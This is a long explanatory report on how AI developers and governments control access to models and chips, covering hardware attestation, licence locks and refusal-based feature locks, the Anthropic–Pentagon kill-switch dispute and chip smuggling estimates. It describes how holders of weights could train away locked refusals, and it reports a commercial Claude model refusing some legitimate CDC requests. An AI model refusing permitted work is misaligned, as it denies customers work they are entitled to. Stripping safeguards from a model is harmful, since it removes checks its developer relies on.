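Manufacturers have done better against flaws that attackers can exploit through software. Ansari recalls that researchers found a long series of weaknesses in SGX, an older Intel TEE that isolates single programs. Intel addressed many of them with updates. Attestation helps because the signed report can include the firmware version, so a key service can refuse any machine that has not installed the update.

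O'Gara and colleagues say that the physical security of today's TEEs is not designed for untrusted operators. Most chip security is meant to protect a device's user from outsiders, but a system that monitors or restricts the user has to treat the user as a possible attacker. Birkholz and colleagues similarly say that, in attestation generally, a verifier may reasonably trust a device on its own premises but not an identical one that belongs to someone else.

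Attestation therefore protects a secret better when someone the secret's holder trusts guards the building. A developer that rents chips from a large cloud company can use a TEE against hackers who break in over the network and against a dishonest administrator working remotely, while the cloud company's guards, cameras and reputation protect the hardware. The bank in the earlier example owns the building, but it has a contract to honour and little reason to attack its own servers. A hostile state that has bought or smuggled the same chips can work on them undisturbed for months. NVIDIA's statement that its design secures a model against the owner of the infrastructure is most convincing when the owner is the cloud company and least convincing when it is the hostile state.

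The usual reply is that the hardware does not have to be tamper-proof. Ansari argues for tamper evidence, meaning that an attack leaves traces an inspector can find. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which combines inspections, surveillance and records of nuclear material to detect cheating. Data centre inspectors could likewise check seals on the machines, review video and open a sample of the chips.

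Random inspections are better at catching tampering that affects many chips than tampering that affects only a few. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, and inspectors examine 200 at random and always notice tampering on the ones they examine. If the operator has altered 100 chips, the inspectors have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered a single chip, the chance is 2%. Understating the size of a large training run would probably involve altering many chips, so inspections should work fairly well against it. They are less useful against theft of encrypted weights, which may take only one compromised machine and would already be complete by the time an inspector found a broken seal.

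To protect weights, the hardware would have to respond to tampering immediately. O'Gara and colleagues describe enclosures that sense an intrusion and delete the keys inside. Some commercial security devices already do this. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off a lot of heat, and false alarms would be expensive. If each of 10,000 chips had a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm in a year, the operator would expect ten unnecessary shutdowns a year, any of which might interrupt a training run.

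For agreements between states, Harack and colleagues instead propose a data centre that both sides verify and that runs computations without exposing either side's secrets. Neither side would then have to trust hardware that only the other side guards. But both would have to agree on the building, equipment and software before they could use the data centre to check anything.

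## Licences and locks on models run by customers

Some customers, such as the bank described earlier, cannot send their data to a developer's servers. An intelligence agency may work on a network with no internet connection. A developer can still sell to them by installing its model on their machines, an arrangement between hosting the model and publishing its weights. The customer then has the weights, or an encrypted copy of them, so the developer cannot end access by cancelling an account.

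A developer can use a legal licence or a licence lock to keep some control over a model that customers run. A legal licence is a contract that forbids certain uses, such as surveillance, and lets the developer sue a customer who breaks it, but it does not stop the model from doing the forbidden work. A licence lock is a technical feature that stops the model from working without a valid authorisation. It usually depends on things a computer can check, such as the date, the machine or a key, so it can rarely block use for a particular purpose.

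### What a legal licence can achieve

A developer can set licence conditions for people who already have a model's weights. Meta's licence for Llama 4, an open-weight model released in April 2025, lets anyone use, change and share the model for free on certain conditions. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 4 came out needs separate permission. Anyone who distributes the model must pass on the licence and display the words "Built with Llama". An attached policy forbids many uses, including military work, weapons development and the operation of critical infrastructure.

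If someone breaks these terms, Meta may terminate the licence, and that person must stop using the model and delete it. Disputes go to courts in California, where Meta could seek damages or an order to stop. For any of these remedies to work, Meta must learn of the breach, identify who is responsible and reach them through a court they have reason to obey. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese army published a paper on a military tool they had built from an earlier Llama model. Meta said the use was unauthorised, but had no technical means of stopping it.

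A legal licence therefore works best against an identifiable company with assets and a reputation in a country where the developer can sue. Most customers who pay to have a model installed are companies of this kind. The licence does little against a thief, who never agreed to it.

### Four kinds of lock

The simplest lock is an expiring licence file. The developer digitally signs a small file that names the customer, the permitted machine and an end date. When the model's software starts, it checks the signature and the date, and stops if the signature is invalid or the date has passed. This needs no network connection, but the developer has to choose the date in advance and can't bring it forward later. The check also runs on a machine the developer doesn't control, which is one reason Shevlane rated such keys less secure than hosting.

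With a licence server, the software instead asks the developer or a reseller for an approval that lasts a limited time. The supply is therefore continuous, and the developer can end it by refusing to renew the approval. But a broken connection has the same effect on the software as a refusal, because in both cases no new approval arrives. Suppose the software renews its approval every day and each approval lasts 30 days. A customer who loses their connection can then keep using the model for at least 29 days, but so can a customer the developer has barred. If approvals last an hour, revocation takes effect within an hour, but any fault at the developer's end that lasts longer than that stops every customer's model.

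A developer that encrypts the weights can release the decryption key only to a machine that passes attestation, as in the bank's case, or store the key permanently in the customer's hardware. The second option lets the model work offline indefinitely, but the developer can no longer withhold the key.

The fourth kind, still mostly a subject of research, alters the model itself so that it performs badly unless somebody supplies a secret key.

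| Lock | What must stay secret | Who holds the secret | Does it work offline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence file | The key that signs licences | Developer | Yes, until the end date |
| Licence server | The key that signs approvals, and the customer's credential | Developer or reseller, and customer | Only until the last approval runs out |
| Encrypted weights | The decryption key and the decrypted weights | Developer, then the customer's protected hardware | Yes if the hardware stores the key, otherwise usually until a restart |
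| Model that needs a key | The key | Developer, then the customer or its chip | Yes |

The last two locks have to put their secret, in some form, on equipment the customer holds, because the model could not run otherwise. *LoREnc* (2026), which describes a method for encrypting models on users' own devices, acknowledges this limit. It assumes that a trusted execution environment protects the keys, and it does not cover key leaks or physical attacks on the hardware. These exclusions matter because the owner of a device always has physical access to it. The method aims for practical resistance to attempts to reconstruct the weights, but does not formally guarantee that recovery is impossible.

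### Research on models that need a key

In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the developer finds a few weights on which the model's behaviour depends heavily and changes them enough to make the model unusable. The developer keeps a record of their positions and original values as the key, and anyone who has it can restore the model.

*LLA* (2025) puts the key in the accelerator chip that runs the model. The developer rearranges some of the model's internal calculations according to the key, so the model works correctly only on a chip with the right key and performs much worse with a wrong one. *LLA* reports negligible effects on speed, power use and chip area, but the chip needs built-in locking circuits, so the developer would have to persuade a chip maker to add them.

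A lock can also apply to a single ability. *Locket* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) describes a system for chatbot companies that want to charge separately for features such as mathematics or coding. For each feature, the company trains a small add-on that makes the model refuse to perform it, then combines the add-ons for the features a customer hasn't bought. In the paper's tests, the model refused every ordinary request for a locked feature and lost less than 7% of its performance on the others, and fewer than 5% of attacks on the lock succeeded.

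These results are good, but they are for a hosted model, whose users see only its answers. A customer with the weights could train the model further and perhaps remove the refusals. The customer could also keep trying without anyone noticing. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 14 attempts succeeded would be about 51%. A company that hosts the model could close the account long before the 14th attempt.

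*Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a lock that needs no secret, so a developer could use it even on weights it publishes. The design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. The method replaces parts of a model with substitutes meant to preserve its performance in normal use while making it harder to train further. Training takes more memory and becomes less stable, and the step that works out how to adjust the weights takes disproportionately more computation. The claimed protection covers only further training. The lock may therefore hinder someone who wants to remove trained refusals, but anyone can still run the model as it is, inspect it and move it to other hardware.

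Locking is still a small field. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image and video models, finds locking much less developed than methods for proving ownership afterwards, such as watermarks. A watermark is a hidden mark that identifies a model or its output. It helps enforce a legal licence by providing evidence of a breach, but doesn't prevent one. Because the field is small, few outsiders have tried to break these locks, so most of the evidence that they work comes from the papers that introduced them.

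A leaked key to a locked model also does more lasting damage than a leaked API key. The developer can use a new key for the next version, but the old key still opens every copy of the old version.

### Two older locks

The companies behind AACS, which encrypts Blu-ray and HD DVD discs, had this problem in 2007. Every player had to contain secret keys to show a film. Early that year people published keys that opened the discs then on sale. The body that licensed AACS demanded that websites remove one of the keys, which led many more people to post it. The licensing body also changed the keys for new discs, but the old keys still opened discs already sold, and somebody published a replacement key within days of the first discs that used it going on sale.

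Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining failed because of the company's own mistake. In February 2021 it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card for games, with a feature that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia wanted to keep the cards available for people who played games. It said the chip, its firmware and its driver checked one another to prevent anyone from removing the limit. In March, Nvidia released a test driver that lifted the limit on some machines. The company said it had included internal development code by accident and withdrew the driver, but people had already downloaded it.

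From May 2021, Nvidia sold revised cards that required a newer driver, but the earlier cards stayed the same. A year later, miners could download software that restored full speed on the limited cards. Ethereum mining ended in September 2022, so the limit no longer mattered there.

Both locks are well known because they failed, so the average lock is probably stronger. They were also sold to millions of anonymous buyers, many of whom wanted the locks removed, whereas a developer that installs a model for a hundred companies knows who they are and has a contract with each. But one leak was enough to defeat AACS, and in the Nvidia case the leak came from the company that made the lock. In both cases the remedy worked only for products not yet sold.

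### The dispute over Claude in military systems

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department argued in court over whether a developer can disable a model it has already delivered. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through Anthropic's partner companies since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the model for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused on 26 February, and within a week Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which shut it out of defence contracts.

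The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Anthropic's restrictions as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. Anthropic also could not see how the department used the model. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored the risk of each request, but the monitor could not block anything and Anthropic could not read the scores.

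The department nevertheless feared that Anthropic could shut the model off remotely. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" the model or alter its behaviour during military operations. He was concerned partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad, which he wrote raised concerns that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that he had misunderstood the episode. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

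Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, replied that the company had "no back door or remote kill switch" and that its staff could not log in to a government system to change or stop a running model. A model does not change after installation. To alter one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the government tests before approving it. Michael had also pointed to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. Anthropic answered that only the department could give them access to an installed model, and they would work under its supervision.

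By August the government had largely stopped arguing that Anthropic had a back door, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. The California district court found that the government had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence about a back door, and noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. On 27 August the court set aside one of the two designations, finding among other things that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

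The appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The law it applied defines supply chain risk more broadly. On the kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The vote was two to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. She thought the law was not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Case*.

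The majority's answer concerns future versions and does not contradict what Anthropic said about models already installed. An installed version is a one-time supply that the department could technically keep using indefinitely. New versions are a continuous supply, and Anthropic could stop providing them or train them differently. A customer that wants the latest model depends on its developer in this way, but it would depend just as much on any other developer of closed models. The department's case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether it trusted the company.

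Testing a model before installation reduces the customer's need to trust the developer but doesn't remove it. Testers may miss behaviour that appears only in situations they didn't think of. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and the court found no sign of malice. Refusals that a developer trains into a model can thus obstruct a customer without any remote switch, though the customer can find many of them by testing.

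### Who should hold the switch

A developer has good reasons to want a way to switch off models it installs for customers. A customer may use the model for something dangerous or stop paying, thieves may take the machine, or researchers may find a serious flaw in the safeguards. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 within hours because it hosted the model, but it could not have done the same with a copy on a government network.

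But a switch alone would have done little to enforce Anthropic's two prohibitions. The company could not see what the department was doing with Claude, so it would have had to rely on press reports or a contractor's word to know when to act. Stopping the model would also have ended permitted work, such as analysing foreign intelligence. To block only the prohibited uses, Anthropic would have had to monitor military work in detail, which a defence ministry is even less likely to accept than a switch.

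The customer's objection is also serious. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the designation, argues that the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses (Thayer, 2026, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

His argument is stronger against a switch than against Anthropic's contract, because a contract can't halt an operation halfway through. A switch would also be a target, since an enemy who gained control of it could shut down every system that relied on the model.

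A government may also be able to overrule a developer that refuses. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions. He did not, but the threat shows that refusal is less secure when the customer is the developer's own government. His department also needed Claude enough to allow up to six months to replace it. Anthropic argued that nobody who really feared sabotage would have kept using Claude for that long.

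An expiring licence is a possible compromise. Both sides know the end date in advance, so the customer can plan for it, and the developer can't cut off the model in the middle of an operation because of a new disagreement. But the developer also has to tolerate misuse until the licence runs out. If the developer is equally likely to discover misuse on any day of a 90-day licence, it will wait an average of 45 days for the model to stop. It also still depends on the lock working on a machine that the customer controls.

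## What chip export controls have and have not stopped

A lock on a model has to work on a machine that somebody else owns, whereas export controls keep that person from getting the machine. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send advanced AI chips to China, to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can use to develop and run leading models. The US government mainly controls access to these chips, though a chip designer such as Nvidia can also refuse to sell them.

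Chips looked easier to withhold than software because, as Sastry and colleagues argued, nobody can copy them and very few companies can make the best ones. Both points still hold, but smugglers can carry chips across borders, Chinese companies can rent them in other countries, and Chinese factories can make weaker ones.

### What the rules cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides on licences and looks for violations. It relies on trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and checks on buyers abroad, according to Jacob Feldgoise, who studies chip controls at Georgetown University (quoted in Tavenner, 2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*). BIS can also send a chip company an "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence to supply a particular customer. The Justice Department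 prosecutes people who break the rules.

The rules have changed direction several times. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, describe most of the main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Advanced chips above certain technical limits need a licence for China |
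| October 2023 | The Commerce Department tightens the limits and widens their scope |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule sets out worldwide licensing and covers some model weights |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier rules, also needs a licence |
| May 2025 | The department says it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | The United States lifts its restrictions on the H20, and China then restricts imports of it |
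| January 2026 | BIS begins to consider sales of the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | BIS extends licensing to some rented computing power and to five more countries, and repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule |

BIS added the five countries, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Buyers there with an American parent company are exempt, though the exporter has to report the sale. The repeal also removed the export category that the AI Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. The government can still restrict a particular model under export law, as its order against Fable 5 showed, but its standing rules mainly cover chips.

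### Approved sales of the H200

In January 2026, BIS revised its policy for reviewing applications to export the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). It had normally refused these applications before. The change did not cover Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H200. But Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, cite an estimate that the H200 is six times as powerful as the H20, the best chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy before the change.

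An applicant for a licence to sell chips to China must show that the sale will not reduce the supply available to American customers, that the Chinese buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the chips. Because the chips must enter the United States for testing, the government can collect a 25% tariff on them. Shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users. Licences also require buyers to disclose who will use the chips remotely. Tang and Tran doubt that anyone can enforce these conditions well once the chips are in China, where a buyer can pass them on and a shell company can hide the real user.

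On 19 November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing records for December 2025 to May 2026. BIS approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips in that period, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 3.4 million companies had asked to ship. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, although some approved buyers were added to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

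U.S. records label the AI chips approved for China "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). By late February Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, a Commerce Department official told Congress. FDD's *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers* (2026) reports that in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, confirmed some purchases but said there had been "very few shipments".

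The US government has largely moved from refusing sales of this class of chip to China to allowing them on conditions. China may now be restricting these sales more than the US is. Tang and Tran describe reports that Beijing approves imports selectively, and sometimes only if the buyer also purchases a minimum share of Chinese-made chips.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. This matches Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000. Epoch is 90% confident that the number lies between 211,000 and 1.086 million.

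Epoch also gives its estimate in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, because newer chips do more work. Its figures imply that one Blackwell B200 counts as about two and a half H100s. In these units, the median is 660,000 and the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch reached these numbers by combining two estimates, giving more weight to the first. For the first, it added up the diversions from the lawful supply chain that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, reduced the total to allow for false or exaggerated claims, and then increased it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, which gave a median of about 700,000.

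The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Suppose, for illustration, that 150,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases reached China. The total would be 1.5 million if those cases were 10% of all smuggling, 600,000 if they were 25%, and about 190,000 if they were 80%. Epoch considers detection rates from 10% to 80% and takes 25% as its median, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud have found rates of 25% and 33%. That is a sensible way to guess, but chip smuggling may be detected at a different rate from those crimes.

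The total from detected smuggling cases is usually described as a minimum, but it is one only if the allegations are correct. The cases Epoch lists add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from two: the prosecution of people who worked for the server maker Supermicro, and the suspicions about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. No court has confirmed the allegations in either case. Epoch therefore calls the total neither a floor nor a ceiling, though it thinks the true figure is almost certainly higher. Most smuggling may be undetected, according to Feldgoise, and some cases the authorities know about are not yet public because investigations take time.

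Other estimates are similar. A model from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended that model to 2025 and got 378,000 for the two years. Epoch also based part of its method on the CNAS model, so the three estimates could share the same mistakes.

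Trade statistics offer a more independent check on smuggling. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Importers have little reason to hide smuggled chips from Chinese customs, because selling them is legal in China. The $3.2 billion gap suggests large-scale smuggling but does not prove it, because trade records can also differ for innocent reasons.

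### Prosecutions and three pathways

In the largest American case, which became public in March 2026, the Justice Department charged several Supermicro employees and arrested an executive of the company. Prosecutors say they sent $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a front company that could not have stored or used so many, and that brokers moved most of them on to China. According to the indictment, $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch infers from other passages that at least half of the total did. These are accusations, and the defendants have not been convicted on this evidence. The evidence is stronger in a smaller case, where a plea deal involving the company Hao Global indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

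Other governments have found smuggled chips. Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers containing AI chips worth $12 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*. The chips' value is less than half a percent of the gap in the trade records.

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, looked for traces of smuggling in Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, describes three pathways by which restricted chips probably reach Chinese users:

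- *Purchases by universities and research institutes.* Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers have ties to the government and the defence industry.
- *Shipments through other countries.* Between 2023 and 2025, 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China.
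- *Unclear ownership.* Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the people who ultimately own it may have ties to China.

The first two pathways together account for about $15 million, or 0.6% of the value in the Supermicro case. Because C4ADS counted only chips that the documents name, this is poor evidence of volume, though it is good evidence of routes. The evidence for the third pathway does not show any chip entering China, but it suggests that a seller may be unable to tell who controls one of its biggest customers.

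Feldgoise thinks the structure of the trade makes smuggling easier. American companies design most of the AI chips sold abroad, but other companies make them outside the United States, where American police have less chance to intervene. A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Feldgoise describes BIS's realistic goal as finding and breaking up large smuggling rings. Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would require location checks to help with this.

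### Renting chips outside China

Chinese companies that can rent chips in Malaysia don't need to smuggle them. Until November 2026, American rules generally allowed such rentals, as long as the customer was not on a sanctions list and did not use the chips for a forbidden purpose. Tang and Tran called cloud services a "path of least resistance" for companies that could not buy the chips. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, referred to reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

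The chips may also belong to companies in the United States. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or resold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

There seems to be no good public estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch's smuggling figures exclude it, so they understate what Chinese developers can use, possibly by a lot.

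The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. BIS (2026) said its purpose was to stop companies from using remote access to get round the limits on shipping chips. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure of speed that BIS uses. An H200 scores a little under 16,000 points, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that work together as one are counted as a single data centre.

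Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. It is too early to know how many will apply or how many BIS will refuse.

Driving Chinese developers out of foreign data centres could make matters worse if they replace rented chips, which a cloud company can cut off, with smuggled ones, which nobody can recall. Tang and Tran warn that tighter cloud rules might increase the pressure to smuggle. They also discuss how hard it is to choose a threshold. A low one catches more of the projects that worry governments but subjects more ordinary researchers and companies to monitoring.

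### Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips could weaken the premise of Need by doing the same job. The main supplier is Huawei, whose AI chips carry the name Ascend. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* compares the combined computing power of all the AI chips that Huawei and Nvidia produce in a year. It deliberately assumes very high Huawei output, with a 2025 figure twice the highest public estimate:

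| Year | Huawei chips, on CFR's assumption | Share of Nvidia's total computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | About 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | About 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | About 2% |

CFR expects Huawei's share to fall even though its output at least doubles each year, because it expects Nvidia's chips to improve and grow in number faster. It attributes Huawei's lag to the limits of SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's chips. American and allied controls on chipmaking machines have left SMIC with an older production process. The controls on machines therefore make the controls on chips more effective, by keeping Huawei's chips a weak substitute for Nvidia's.

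SMIC may be able to make up some of the difference by producing more chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Ascend chips. It also found that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 had depended on a stockpile of chip components from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. Some of the output that looked like Chinese independence therefore came from foreign supply, and growth after the stockpile runs out will be a better test of whether China can make the chips itself.

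Tang and Tran report that experts generally rate the H200 ahead of Huawei's products, chip for chip, in software, in linking many chips together, and in energy efficiency. The gap narrows when engineers tune their software closely to the Chinese hardware.

Need depends on whether a Chinese developer can get enough chips of some kind, so Nvidia's worldwide output is also an imperfect measure of it. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that about a million H200s would be more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make in 2026, which implies domestic output of fewer than about 500,000. Epoch's median estimate for chips smuggled during 2025 is 280,000. Domestic production is thus a substantial source of supply for China, but it is far smaller than the 3.4 million chips that companies asked permission to send there. Some of those applications may overstate demand, because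 companies that expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

### What Jensen Huang told Congress

Refusing to supply chips works only if the supplier notices where they are going and is willing to lose a sale. Both conditions are at issue in Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed. According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 is the main reason to suspect that Megaspeed sent chips to China, but it does not show where the chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

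According to CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that he was certain nobody was diverting the company's chips to China. On 1 December 2026, two House committees questioned him in private for about 11 hours. In his prepared statement, he said that Nvidia had complied with the export laws, that it had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted any.

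Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had admitted under oath during the interview that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The committee's Republicans said Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it.

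Two days later Huang repeated the main concession in public, telling the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed the supply chain, saying the smuggling happens several sales after Nvidia's own. He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips, and said it had found no proof against Megaspeed but was investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

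Huang also said Nvidia had tried to inspect its shipments to Megaspeed. The chips often stayed in boxes for weeks or months, and Nvidia began to suspect that Megaspeed did not want it to check all of them, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang conceded that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive, a possible conflict of interest because Megaspeed was a very large customer. He denied giving the executive sensitive information.

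This testimony shows that Nvidia could refuse to supply a customer, as it did when it blocked Megaspeed in June 2025 without a legal order. But Gioino reports that Commerce Department investigators had asked for its Megaspeed sales records the month before, so Nvidia may have acted because the government was already investigating. By then Nvidia had supplied chips worth billions of dollars. Nothing made public so far proves that Nvidia knew of any diversion, but it had a strong commercial reason not to investigate closely, and its chief executive could not say what checks it had made.

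The government's record is not much better. Nvidia says that BIS never blacklisted Megaspeed or sent an "is informed" letter about it. Meeks has asked why officials did not tell Nvidia of their concerns, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has blamed Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. When Nvidia and the government share control over sales, each can wait for the other to act. Nvidia could treat the lack of a warning as permission to sell, while the government could leave it to Nvidia to know its customers.

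### Whether scarcity counts as success

One could conclude from this evidence that the controls have failed. Epoch's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and the top of its range is more than half. These figures don't include rented chips. Chinese developers have also kept producing strong models, including Kimi K3.

The other reading is that the controls were never going to keep out every chip, and that they work by making computing power scarcer and more expensive. Epoch puts the smuggled total at about 3% of the world's AI computing power, roughly what one American developer, xAI, had at the time. If that was a third of China's total, China had about 9% of the world's computing power, and would have had about 6% without the smuggled chips. Either share is very small for the country with the second-largest economy.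 Epoch also notes that smuggled chips may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so the same budget buys fewer of them.

The evidence fits the second reading better but doesn't prove it. Nobody knows how many chips China would have bought without the controls, and Beijing has caused part of the shortage since 2025 by restricting imports of the H20 and apparently of the H200. The mark-up on smuggled chips also partly compensates smugglers for their risk, so it doesn't measure scarcity alone. Still, buyers would be unlikely to pay it if they could easily rent enough computing power or get enough good chips from Huawei.

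Which reading is right also depends on what the controls are meant to prevent. Training a leading model takes a very large number of chips in one place or closely linked, and much of the black market deals in smaller lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Smuggling on that scale is a poor way to build such a large cluster, although the Supermicro case suggests that some buyers obtained many more chips.

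Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. The Chinese institutions in C4ADS's records bought 56 restricted chips in about half a year, close to the 64 that Moonshot recommends to run Kimi K3. Those records cover only a fraction of the trade. If Epoch's median estimate of the number of smuggled chips is right, those chips could run more than 7,000 copies of a model that size, so the controls have done little to prevent China from running finished models.

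The H200 sales also test Egan and Heim's argument that easy access to American computing power gives China less reason to build its own. When Washington offered the H200, Beijing rationed imports and kept promoting Chinese chips. Tang and Tran conclude that the sales help Chinese developers in the short term without changing that policy. The controls may have helped prompt China's effort to replace American chips, but that effort has continued since they were relaxed.

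## Checking where exported chips are

Location verification, meaning any method of checking where an exported chip is, can help a government stop smuggling by showing which chips have gone missing. It does not itself withhold anything from the people who have those chips. If a customer's chips turn up in the wrong country, the chip designer can stop selling to that customer, BIS can refuse further licences, and prosecutors can open a case, but the missing chips stay where the smugglers took them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats such checks as a way to detect violations, which officials then have to investigate and punish.

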